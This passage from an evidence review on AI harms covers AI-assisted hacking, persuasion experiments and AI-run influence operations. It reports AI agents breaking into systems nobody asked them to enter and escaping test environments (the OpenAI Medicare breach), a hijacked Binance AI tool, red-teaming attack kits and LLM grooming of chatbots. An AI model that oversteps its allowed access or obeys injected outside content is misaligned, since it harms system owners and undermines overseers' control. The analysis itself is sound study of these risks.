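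Tentler's objection looks weaker now, because by late 2026 many groups were getting agents to hack for them. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is still hard to interpret. Hackers have long used ordinary programs to scan thousands of machines, so a large share of the steps in an attack can be automated without AI. If Claude did 90 steps out of 100 and people did the 10 that required judgement, the group might have managed nearly as well with older tools. As with the suspected biological plots, there is no control group, so we can't tell how much difference the model made.

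Anthropic's evidence that Claude took part is much better, because the company could read the attackers' instructions and the model's replies. But outsiders had to trust its summary, because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the full records.

### Cheap models and ready-made attack tools

Anthropic could ban these attackers because they were using its service, but it could not have stopped them from running an open-weight model on their own computers, where an attacker can try again after a refusal.

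CrowdStrike, a security company, is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some use older open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it how to look. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found a flaw and used it. This is only one case, but the agent's part in it is fairly clear because the investigators knew what the attacker had asked for.

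The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that downloadable models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. A company that withholds a dangerous model may therefore give defenders about half a year before a downloadable model matches it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of serious flaws, on 7 April 2026. If the same lag applied to it, a downloadable model would have caught up in October or early November. A downloadable equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated Critical on 5 November, would follow in May or June 2027. These dates are rough, because the lag could change and may be longer for models that developers never released to the public.

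The groups that CrowdStrike describes were succeeding with older models, so the arrival of open-weight models as good as Mythos Preview does not by itself explain the rise in attacks in autumn 2026. Much of the attackers' improvement seems to have come from the software around the model, often called a *harness*, which gives the model tools, records what it has tried and controls when it asks a person for help.

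Some of this software was free. Security firms use it for *red teaming*, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses, but criminals can use it too. The best known program, Artex, came out in July 2026. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) says that attackers were misusing it within weeks, and that it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Removing it seems to have achieved little. A search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 exposed control panels for Artex, and about 90 per cent of them first appeared after the removal. The count includes some panels that belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

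Some attackers also use closed models, buying access from illegal resellers. A developer that finds a reseller's account can close it, but may not know who the reseller's customers are.

### The rise in autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. On 22 September the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November his *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) said that experts still had not seen such a rise.

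Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements could both be true. If there were 100 attacks every month and the number in which hackers used AI went from 5 to 40, AI-assisted attacks would have risen eightfold with no change in the total. Victims can also take weeks to discover a break-in, so a rise that began in September might not have been visible at the start of November. The NCSC did not publish a count, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from new attacks and how much from existing attackers starting to use AI.

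The NCSC bases its statement on reports from organisations in several sectors that had suffered attacks with red-teaming software. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, notes that these tools are "noisy", meaning they make so many attempts that defenders can easily spot them. The agency is therefore probably right about which attacks involved AI, but it may also see a larger share of AI attacks than of quieter ones by skilled people.

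According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that the attackers used were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. A forgotten password or an unprotected system could once go unnoticed for years because no hacker had the patience to search for it, but an AI agent can find it in minutes. So far, this has made hacking worse mainly for badly run organisations.

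David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because defenders cannot use AI as freely. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target's computers, but a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its own network could be badly harmed by a mistake.

#### Japan's breach reports

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. That is about 52 reports a day, up from fewer than 7. The regulator received 2,094 reports between April and mid-October, already more than the 1,256 it received in the whole of the previous fiscal year.

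The increase began before October. Subtracting the 830 leaves 1,264 reports for April to September. Fewer than 600 of those can have come from April to June, so more than 660 must have come from July to September, an average of over 220 a month. The monthly number then roughly quadrupled in half a month.

AI may well have contributed, but the regulator's figures don't establish it. Nippon.com says many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI but gives no number. The figures also count reports, so they don't show how many separate attacks took place in October. Companies must file a report within three to five days of discovering a breach, so some of the October reports could be about earlier break-ins. When hackers get into one cloud provider, every customer whose data they take may have to report separately. If a single provider had 200 affected customers, one attack could account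 for almost a quarter of the October total. A count of separate attacks would be more useful, along with the number in which investigators found traces of an AI tool.

Four of the October breaches each affected more than ten million people, although most of the breaches affected fewer than 100,000. *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) finds that AI let the hackers work on a larger scale, but that they still relied on old systems and weak security to get in. *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (Martins, 2026) reports that Japan's ruling party was calling for an emergency taskforce by late October.

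#### What security companies saw

Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to break-ins, sell security products or insure against attacks. Most reported a sharp rise in October. The table gives some of the results from Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Cisco compared October with its average for 2026, and the others compared it with October 2025.

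| Company | Change in incidents |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled |
| Cisco | More than doubled |
| Kroll | Up 72% |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, with severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Flat, with billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Flat |

Other companies counted requests for help. GuidePoint Security had five times as many calls from regular customers, and Wiz, which Google owns, had three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches. These counts probably exaggerate the rise in break-ins. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June, and each of them presumably called another company, which may have recorded the same break-in again. Worried companies may also have asked for investigations without having been attacked. On 21 October, for example, several European governments took websites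 offline because researchers had used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

These companies turned away paying customers, which they probably wouldn't have done if the demand weren't real, even though they benefit when people are afraid of hackers. Some of the criminals were also short of staff. When one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang said it was too busy and asked the company to wait.

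The survey is good evidence of a widespread but not universal rise in break-ins, and much weaker evidence about the cause. Most of the executives blamed AI, but they were explaining an increase in their total workload, and the figures don't separate the cases that involved AI from the rest. Rapid7's result does fit the NCSC's explanation, because if AI mainly makes common weaknesses easier to exploit, minor intrusions should increase before severe ones do. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders, and described the increase as a year-long climb.

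#### The FBI warning

On 5 December the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations around the world, including governments and police forces, since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order requires the agency to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the FBI's title does not refer to superintelligence in the usual sense.

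The FBI draws on its own investigations and on reports from victims. It recognises an AI agent mainly by how it behaves: it makes decisions very fast and quickly changes a request that has just failed. Sometimes the attacker's software also leaves the tool's name in the victim's records. A well-written conventional program could produce some of the same signs, and the FBI notes that attackers may disguise their tools. Several signs together are reasonably convincing evidence of an AI agent, but they are less direct than the conversations Anthropic could read in 2025.

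The warning confirms that the campaigns happened, but it names no victims and gives no number of attacks, so it doesn't show how large they were. Skinner reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Governments have identified a few of the targets. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that Britain's prime minister said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, and that Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. These are still human crimes, because people choose the targets and supervise the agents that do most of the hands-on work.

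### The Binance theft

On 29 October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the most expensive attack of the autumn. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI holds a North Korean hacking group responsible. Claims Journal mentions the theft among a series of breaches that people in the industry attributed to AI tools, but it is one of the hardest of the autumn's attacks to attribute to AI.

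Binance's investigation, which Futurism described in November, found that the hackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that hijacking the tool was the only new element, and that the hackers could have done everything else without AI.

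Segal's argument is persuasive within its limits. In February 2025 the same North Korean group stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, according to the FBI. The group clearly knew how to carry out very large thefts before the agents of 2026 existed. The Binance theft was about four times as big, but the size of such a theft depends heavily on how much money the hackers find once inside.

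However, AI can still make an old-fashioned step easier. Hackers who prepare for months may use a model to write messages, impersonate a recruiter or study code, and leave no sign of it on the victim's computers. If the hijacked tool was essential to the theft, AI also mattered a great deal as a weak point in the defences. The FBI's December warning covers this danger too, advising companies not to let any internal AI tool that reads material from outsiders make payments without a person's approval.

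Estimates of the harm from AI hacking could therefore include all $6.3 billion or none of it. The full amount should count only if the theft would have failed without AI, and the public evidence does not show whether it would have.

### Agents that broke in unasked

In all these attacks, a person wanted the break-in, but in a smaller group of cases an AI agent entered a system that nobody had asked it to enter. The most politically serious case happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

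Alexander Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Those cases include misbehaviour other than break-ins.

Nobody disputes AI's part in these cases, because the developers ran the agents and admitted what had happened. It is harder to say how common such cases are, because a company that looks carefully and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither. Disclosure can also be slow, as in the Medicare case, where the victim's government waited about three months to hear.

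The agents' aims in these cases are also unclear. Security testers often ask a model to attack something, and an agent that attacks the wrong computer may just be taking its assignment too far. That is still alarming, because the computer's owner suffers the same intrusion whatever the reason. But it is different from an AI system seeking power for itself, and the small direct effects in Australia don't suggest that kind of system.

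Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

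It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to them. The Act excludes research and testing that a developer does before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they never meant to test anything outside the laboratory. The Commission could answer that the agents ended up on real computers belonging to other people, which an exemption for laboratory work was never meant to cover.

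## Experiments that measured AI persuasion

AI's effect is easier to isolate in persuasion than in break-ins, because researchers can try to change volunteers' minds on real political questions, compare the results with a control group, and explain the experiment to the volunteers afterwards. Studies since 2024 have included tens of thousands of people, so we know fairly precisely how much a conversation with AI changes the opinions people give in a survey, though we know much less about its effect outside surveys.

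### Measuring a change of mind

In the usual design, volunteers first rate their agreement with a statement, such as "the minimum wage should rise", on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them to chat with a model that argues for the statement or, in the control group, with one that talks about something unrelated. Afterward, the volunteers rate the statement again. If both groups start at an average of 50, and the group that heard the arguments ends at 62 while the control group ends at 52, the effect is 10 percentage points. The control group is necessary because people can answer the same question differently the second time.

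An average shift of ten points on a 0 to 100 scale could mean that everyone became slightly more supportive, or that one person in ten went from complete opposition to complete support. Some researchers instead count the share of people who support the statement at all, which is easier to relate to votes but isn't directly comparable with an average shift on the scale.

People's ratings of how convincing they found a message are simple to collect but a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it classed its o1 model as a medium risk for persuasion.

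### From conspiracy theories to elections

In an influential early experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

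In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received a few personal details about the participant, such as age and politics. With those details, GPT-4's odds of moving people towards its side were roughly 80 per cent higher than a human opponent's. Without them, its advantage was not statistically significant. Later and much larger experiments found that personal data mattered little, though this result had made it look like the main danger.

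*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the three largest of these experiments, whose samples of British adults total 76,977. The researchers used 19 models, from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, to argue for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. Participants' views shifted by an average of 9.4 points. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

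AI seems to be more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The two studies used different models and designs, but the later result is more convincing because its sample was much larger.

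In a study published in *Nature* the same month, Lin and colleagues worked with voters during real election campaigns. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then talked with a model that argued for one of the two. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reports that support for that candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The models had more effect on people who had opposed the candidate than on supporters. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots also moved voters in Canada and Poland towards the candidate they had liked less.

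A shift of 2 or 3 points is much smaller than the 9.4 points in the British experiments. Most Americans had firm views about Trump by 2024, whereas many people have hardly thought about a given policy. In a related Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was in double digits. Policy experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how many people would change their vote for president.

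Newer models appear to be more persuasive. In late 2024 and early 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with models from later in 2025, in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition, a chat with a model raised the share of supporters by about 20 percentage points, while an advertisement raised it by 13.5. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

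The chatbots in the newer study also wrote far more, with a median of about 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 in the earlier test against campaign advertisements. A chat of that length takes longer than a 30 to 60 second advertisement, so people's exposure to the two was not equal. The extra words may also partly explain the improvement.

### What makes a model persuasive

In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, instructions and training separately. The table shows how many points each change added to the average shift.

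| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person in the conversation | 0.4 |

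The second model in the table is a *reward model*, which Hackenburg and colleagues trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model selected one. This method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could do the same. The leading closed models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

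The weak result for personal information is the most reassuring in the table, because many people had feared that AI would exploit each voter's weaknesses. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data, and none added more than a point. But even a small gain could be useful to a campaign that already holds the data.

Most of the changes that increased persuasion also led the model to make more factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Instructing the model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply instructing it to be persuasive. However, Chen, Kalla and Le found that the same instruction to use facts made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive and had no clear benefit across all the models together.

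Many of the claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of them and rated 81 per cent as accurate, using an AI model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when they told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They also expected nearly 30 per cent of its claims to be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in a typical conversation.

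The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly probably runs out of good ones. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

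Listeners don't seem to notice when a persuader's claims are false. Later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt the persuader had lied. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If this holds outside surveys, voters can't be the main check on accuracy, so the people who build and instruct the models will have to be.

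### Against debaters and canvassers

The same 2026 experiments are the best evidence on whether AI persuasion is already superhuman. Altman had predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman in general. Earlier studies had mostly compared models with ordinary volunteers or fixed advertisements, but Hackenburg and colleagues recruited skilled persuaders, paid them and gave most of them time to prepare. The top four in each skilled group won prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

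| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, topics 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
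| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about 8 more hours of training | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, they made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual was reliably better than the AI. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

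However, the AI could write much faster. A debater's typical message was 54 words long and took 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 55 words and made it wait about as long as a person, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. So the AI argued no better than a champion debater word for word, but it could fit far more argument into the same conversation.

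Whether this counts as superhuman depends partly on the definition. The word seems fair for written conversations between strangers, because a campaign using AI would have no reason to give up its speed advantage over human typists. It is harder to justify for persuasion in general. People speak several times faster than these debaters typed, and listeners cannot skim a spoken argument, so AI would probably have a smaller advantage over the phone. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The study did not test persuasion between friends or colleagues, where trust built up over years may matter more than the number of facts.

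AI's lead over human persuaders also shrank with time. Among people who answered when the researchers contacted them again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A lasting change of nearly two points is still notable for a single chat of about 14 minutes, and it makes it unlikely that people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

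### Opinions and actions

Because people can agree with a cause without acting on it, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. They had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

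Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a conversation with AI made people more likely to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are large effects, though signing a petition takes little effort.

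Arguing with facts was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques produced the most signatures, at 23.7 points, though it was not the best at changing opinions. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who already had. If voting works the same way, AI might be more useful for getting sympathetic people to the polls than the opinion studies suggest. But voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and nobody has shown that the result carries over.

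### From a survey to votes

People in these experiments received money to have a conversation. A campaign has to find people and get them to talk, and then hope that the effect lasts until election day. We can estimate the result by multiplying:

new supporters = adults × share reached × share who have the conversation × shift × share of the shift that lasts.

Chen and colleagues supply numbers for a rough calculation. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 replied to the chatbot at least twice, or 0.88 per cent. In a survey, a conversation raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 points, of which about 5 remained a month later, or 38 per cent. The United States has about 260 million adults. If the advertisement reached half of them, the result would be

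260 million × 0.5 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38 ≈ 57,000 people.

That is about one adult in 4,600. If the chatbot permanently won over everybody who talked with it, the total would be at most about 1.1 million, because only that many people would have the conversation. If the chatbot got no better but everyone who saw the advertisement talked with it, the total would be more than 6 million. Getting more people to talk with the chatbot could therefore raise the total much more than making it more persuasive.

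The estimate of 57,000 is for a policy, and people are harder to persuade about candidates. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, support for a candidate shifted by about 2.5 points, and a third of that shift lasted. With those results, the same advertisement would gain a candidate about 9,500 votes across the country. This treats one point on the scale as one voter in a hundred, which is a rough approximation. Almost no national election is that close, but the US presidential election of 2000 came down to 537 votes in Florida. Even 9,500 may be too high, since Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than paid survey participants were.

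#### The cost of a vote

Chen and colleagues also estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each person it persuaded, compared with about $100 for ordinary video advertising. In their trial without payments to users, running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation and the advertisements needed to get that conversation cost $3.63, so cheaper or better AI would hardly change the total.

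The comparison also depends heavily on Chen and colleagues' assumption that a chatbot keeps its full survey effect in the real world, while an advertisement keeps only 1 per cent because people pay less attention to it outside a survey. That 1 per cent was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. Using the median estimate, 14 per cent, would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per person persuaded, making it roughly seven to ten times cheaper than the chatbot. The study gives a useful method, but it doesn't establish that AI persuasion is cheaper.

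#### Chatbots that people already use

The calculation changes if people come to the chatbot without an advertisement. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that about half of American adults say they use chatbots, and that about 42 per cent of those users search for information with them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters used AI to research their midterm ballots, and even to choose a candidate.

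Suppose that a tenth of those 130 million users discussed the election with a chatbot that leaned towards one candidate, and that the American results applied. The lean would be worth about 108,000 votes, more than ten times as many as the advertising campaign. The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, and there is no evidence that a developer has deliberately done this. But companies with popular chatbots already have reach that a campaign would struggle to buy. A developer could also affect elections unintentionally, if its model recommended one side more often or made more mistakes about the other.

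*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were harder to persuade when they thought the model was politically biased. The experiment had ChatGPT argue against economic misconceptions. This resistance might protect users from obvious bias, but it would work much less well against a slight lean that nobody could see from a single conversation.

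CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some campaigns tried AI text messaging before the 2026 midterms, mostly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them. No published field experiment appears to have measured whether these messages changed anyone's vote. A campaign could test this with a fairly simple design, sending AI messages to a random half of its list and later comparing opinions or turnout in the two halves. The effect would probably be much smaller than in the surveys, because many people would ignore the messages. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

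### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and left it out of its new research categories, which cover dangers that need more study but don't yet qualify for tracking. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

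OpenAI considers many of the problems around persuasion to need solutions from society as a whole, but it does not say which of its tracking criteria persuasion fails to meet. The experiments make it possible to guess. Persuasion is clearly measurable, but it is harder to describe how chatbot conversations would do damage on the scale that OpenAI counts as severe. OpenAI also requires that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, and a change of opinion that mostly fades within months seems to be neither. A lost election is different, because the winner takes office even if voters later change their minds.

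Some critics objected to the removal at the time. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. That view is defensible, and OpenAI also had some support from the evidence of the time. A few weeks later, Chen and colleagues reported that chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

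The 2026 experiments weaken the case for leaving persuasion out of the risks OpenAI tracks. No campaign in 2021, the year OpenAI uses as its baseline, could have given every voter a private conversation with an advocate more persuasive than a champion debater. Rules for OpenAI's own products also don't cover a small open-weight model that somebody else has trained to persuade. Tracking persuasion again would not solve that problem, but it would commit the company to testing how persuasive each new model is before release and publishing the results. Outsiders now learn this mainly from academics, often months after people have started using a model.

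## Influence operations that used AI

Researchers paid the participants in the persuasion experiments, but people who run influence operations have to attract their own readers, and they usually publish articles and comments instead of holding long conversations. Even if AI is very good at changing a participant's mind, it may do little for a propagandist whose work nobody reads. Since 2024, AI companies, universities and governments have documented many real operations, but their reports contain much more about how operators use AI than about the results.

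### What operators use AI for

A small team using an AI model can produce more posts, translate them without the mistakes that used to reveal foreign writers, and reply to its own posts to make them look popular. It can also invent fictional authors for the posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that created fictional Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code that would log in to their accounts automatically and manage replies on several platforms.

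Other operators forge evidence, such as leaked documents, scripts for audio recordings and videos of politicians. Some text may be meant for chatbots, which learn from web pages and search them for answers. An operator who puts a false claim on enough pages may get a chatbot to repeat it to people who never saw those pages. Researchers call this *LLM grooming*, after the large language models behind chatbots.

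Much of the recorded use of AI in influence operations is office work. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI inferred from these reports that there was a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent, which a few social media posts would probably not have revealed.

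### The first takedown reports and the elections of 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI published its first report on influence operations, *AI and Covert Influence Operations*. Over three months it had banned accounts linked to five operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. OpenAI concluded that its models had not meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. It named one of them "Zero Zeno", partly because its campaigns attracted so little engagement. According to an NPR report republished by the radio station WFDD, some of the few real people who responded called the posts fake. Meta, which owns Facebook, had also found operations that used AI. According to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, Meta did not think AI had made them harder to disrupt.

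OpenAI's October 2024 report covered operations aimed at elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union, and Straight Arrow News notes that none of the operations went viral. Britain's Alan Turing Institute counted only 27 viral pieces of AI-made content during that summer's British, French and European Parliament elections. Meta reported in December that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers had rated.

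*No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports that US intelligence agencies found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election. Its sources, people who know the classified assessment, said that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, and that Russia's was the most significant and favoured Donald Trump.

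These findings make it unlikely that AI fakes decided a major election in 2024, but they are less informative about small effects. The Turing Institute counted items that went viral, so it would have missed a fake that spread through private messages. Intelligence agencies can much more easily find out whether somebody tampered with voting machines than whether a video changed anyone's mind.

In January 2024 a US political consultant used automated calls with an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire voters from voting in the primary. Within weeks the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing restrictions on automated calls covered AI-generated voices, and it later fined the consultant $6 million.

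### Influence for hire

In April 2025 Anthropic described a business that sold influence to several clients. The business used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook. It used Claude to write their comments and to decide, based on each persona's politics, whether to have the persona like, share, answer or ignore a real person's post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they posted went viral. Anthropic thought the business was aiming for a lasting presence in political conversations rather than sudden popularity.

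Likes and replies used to take up much of the staff's time in such an operation, so using AI for them was a bigger step than using it to write posts. The case also shows that a single developer may see little of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connects the business to an operation that OpenAI had exposed earlier under the name "A2Z", so the operators had evidently used models from at least two developers.

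In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with government links. The documents describe a system that collects people's posts, builds profiles of them and writes messages tailored to those profiles. They also refer to work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) calls the scale and precision of such operations unprecedented. GoLaxy denied running a network of fake accounts.

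The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do, and perhaps of what it told customers it could do, but weak evidence that its system worked. A company selling propaganda has an incentive to exaggerate its product's power, and in the persuasion experiments, personal data added little. An increase in the number of suppliers may be the more lasting change. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib of the detection firm Alethea argues that AI has lowered costs enough for many more firms to offer such services.

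### Fake experts and fake journalists

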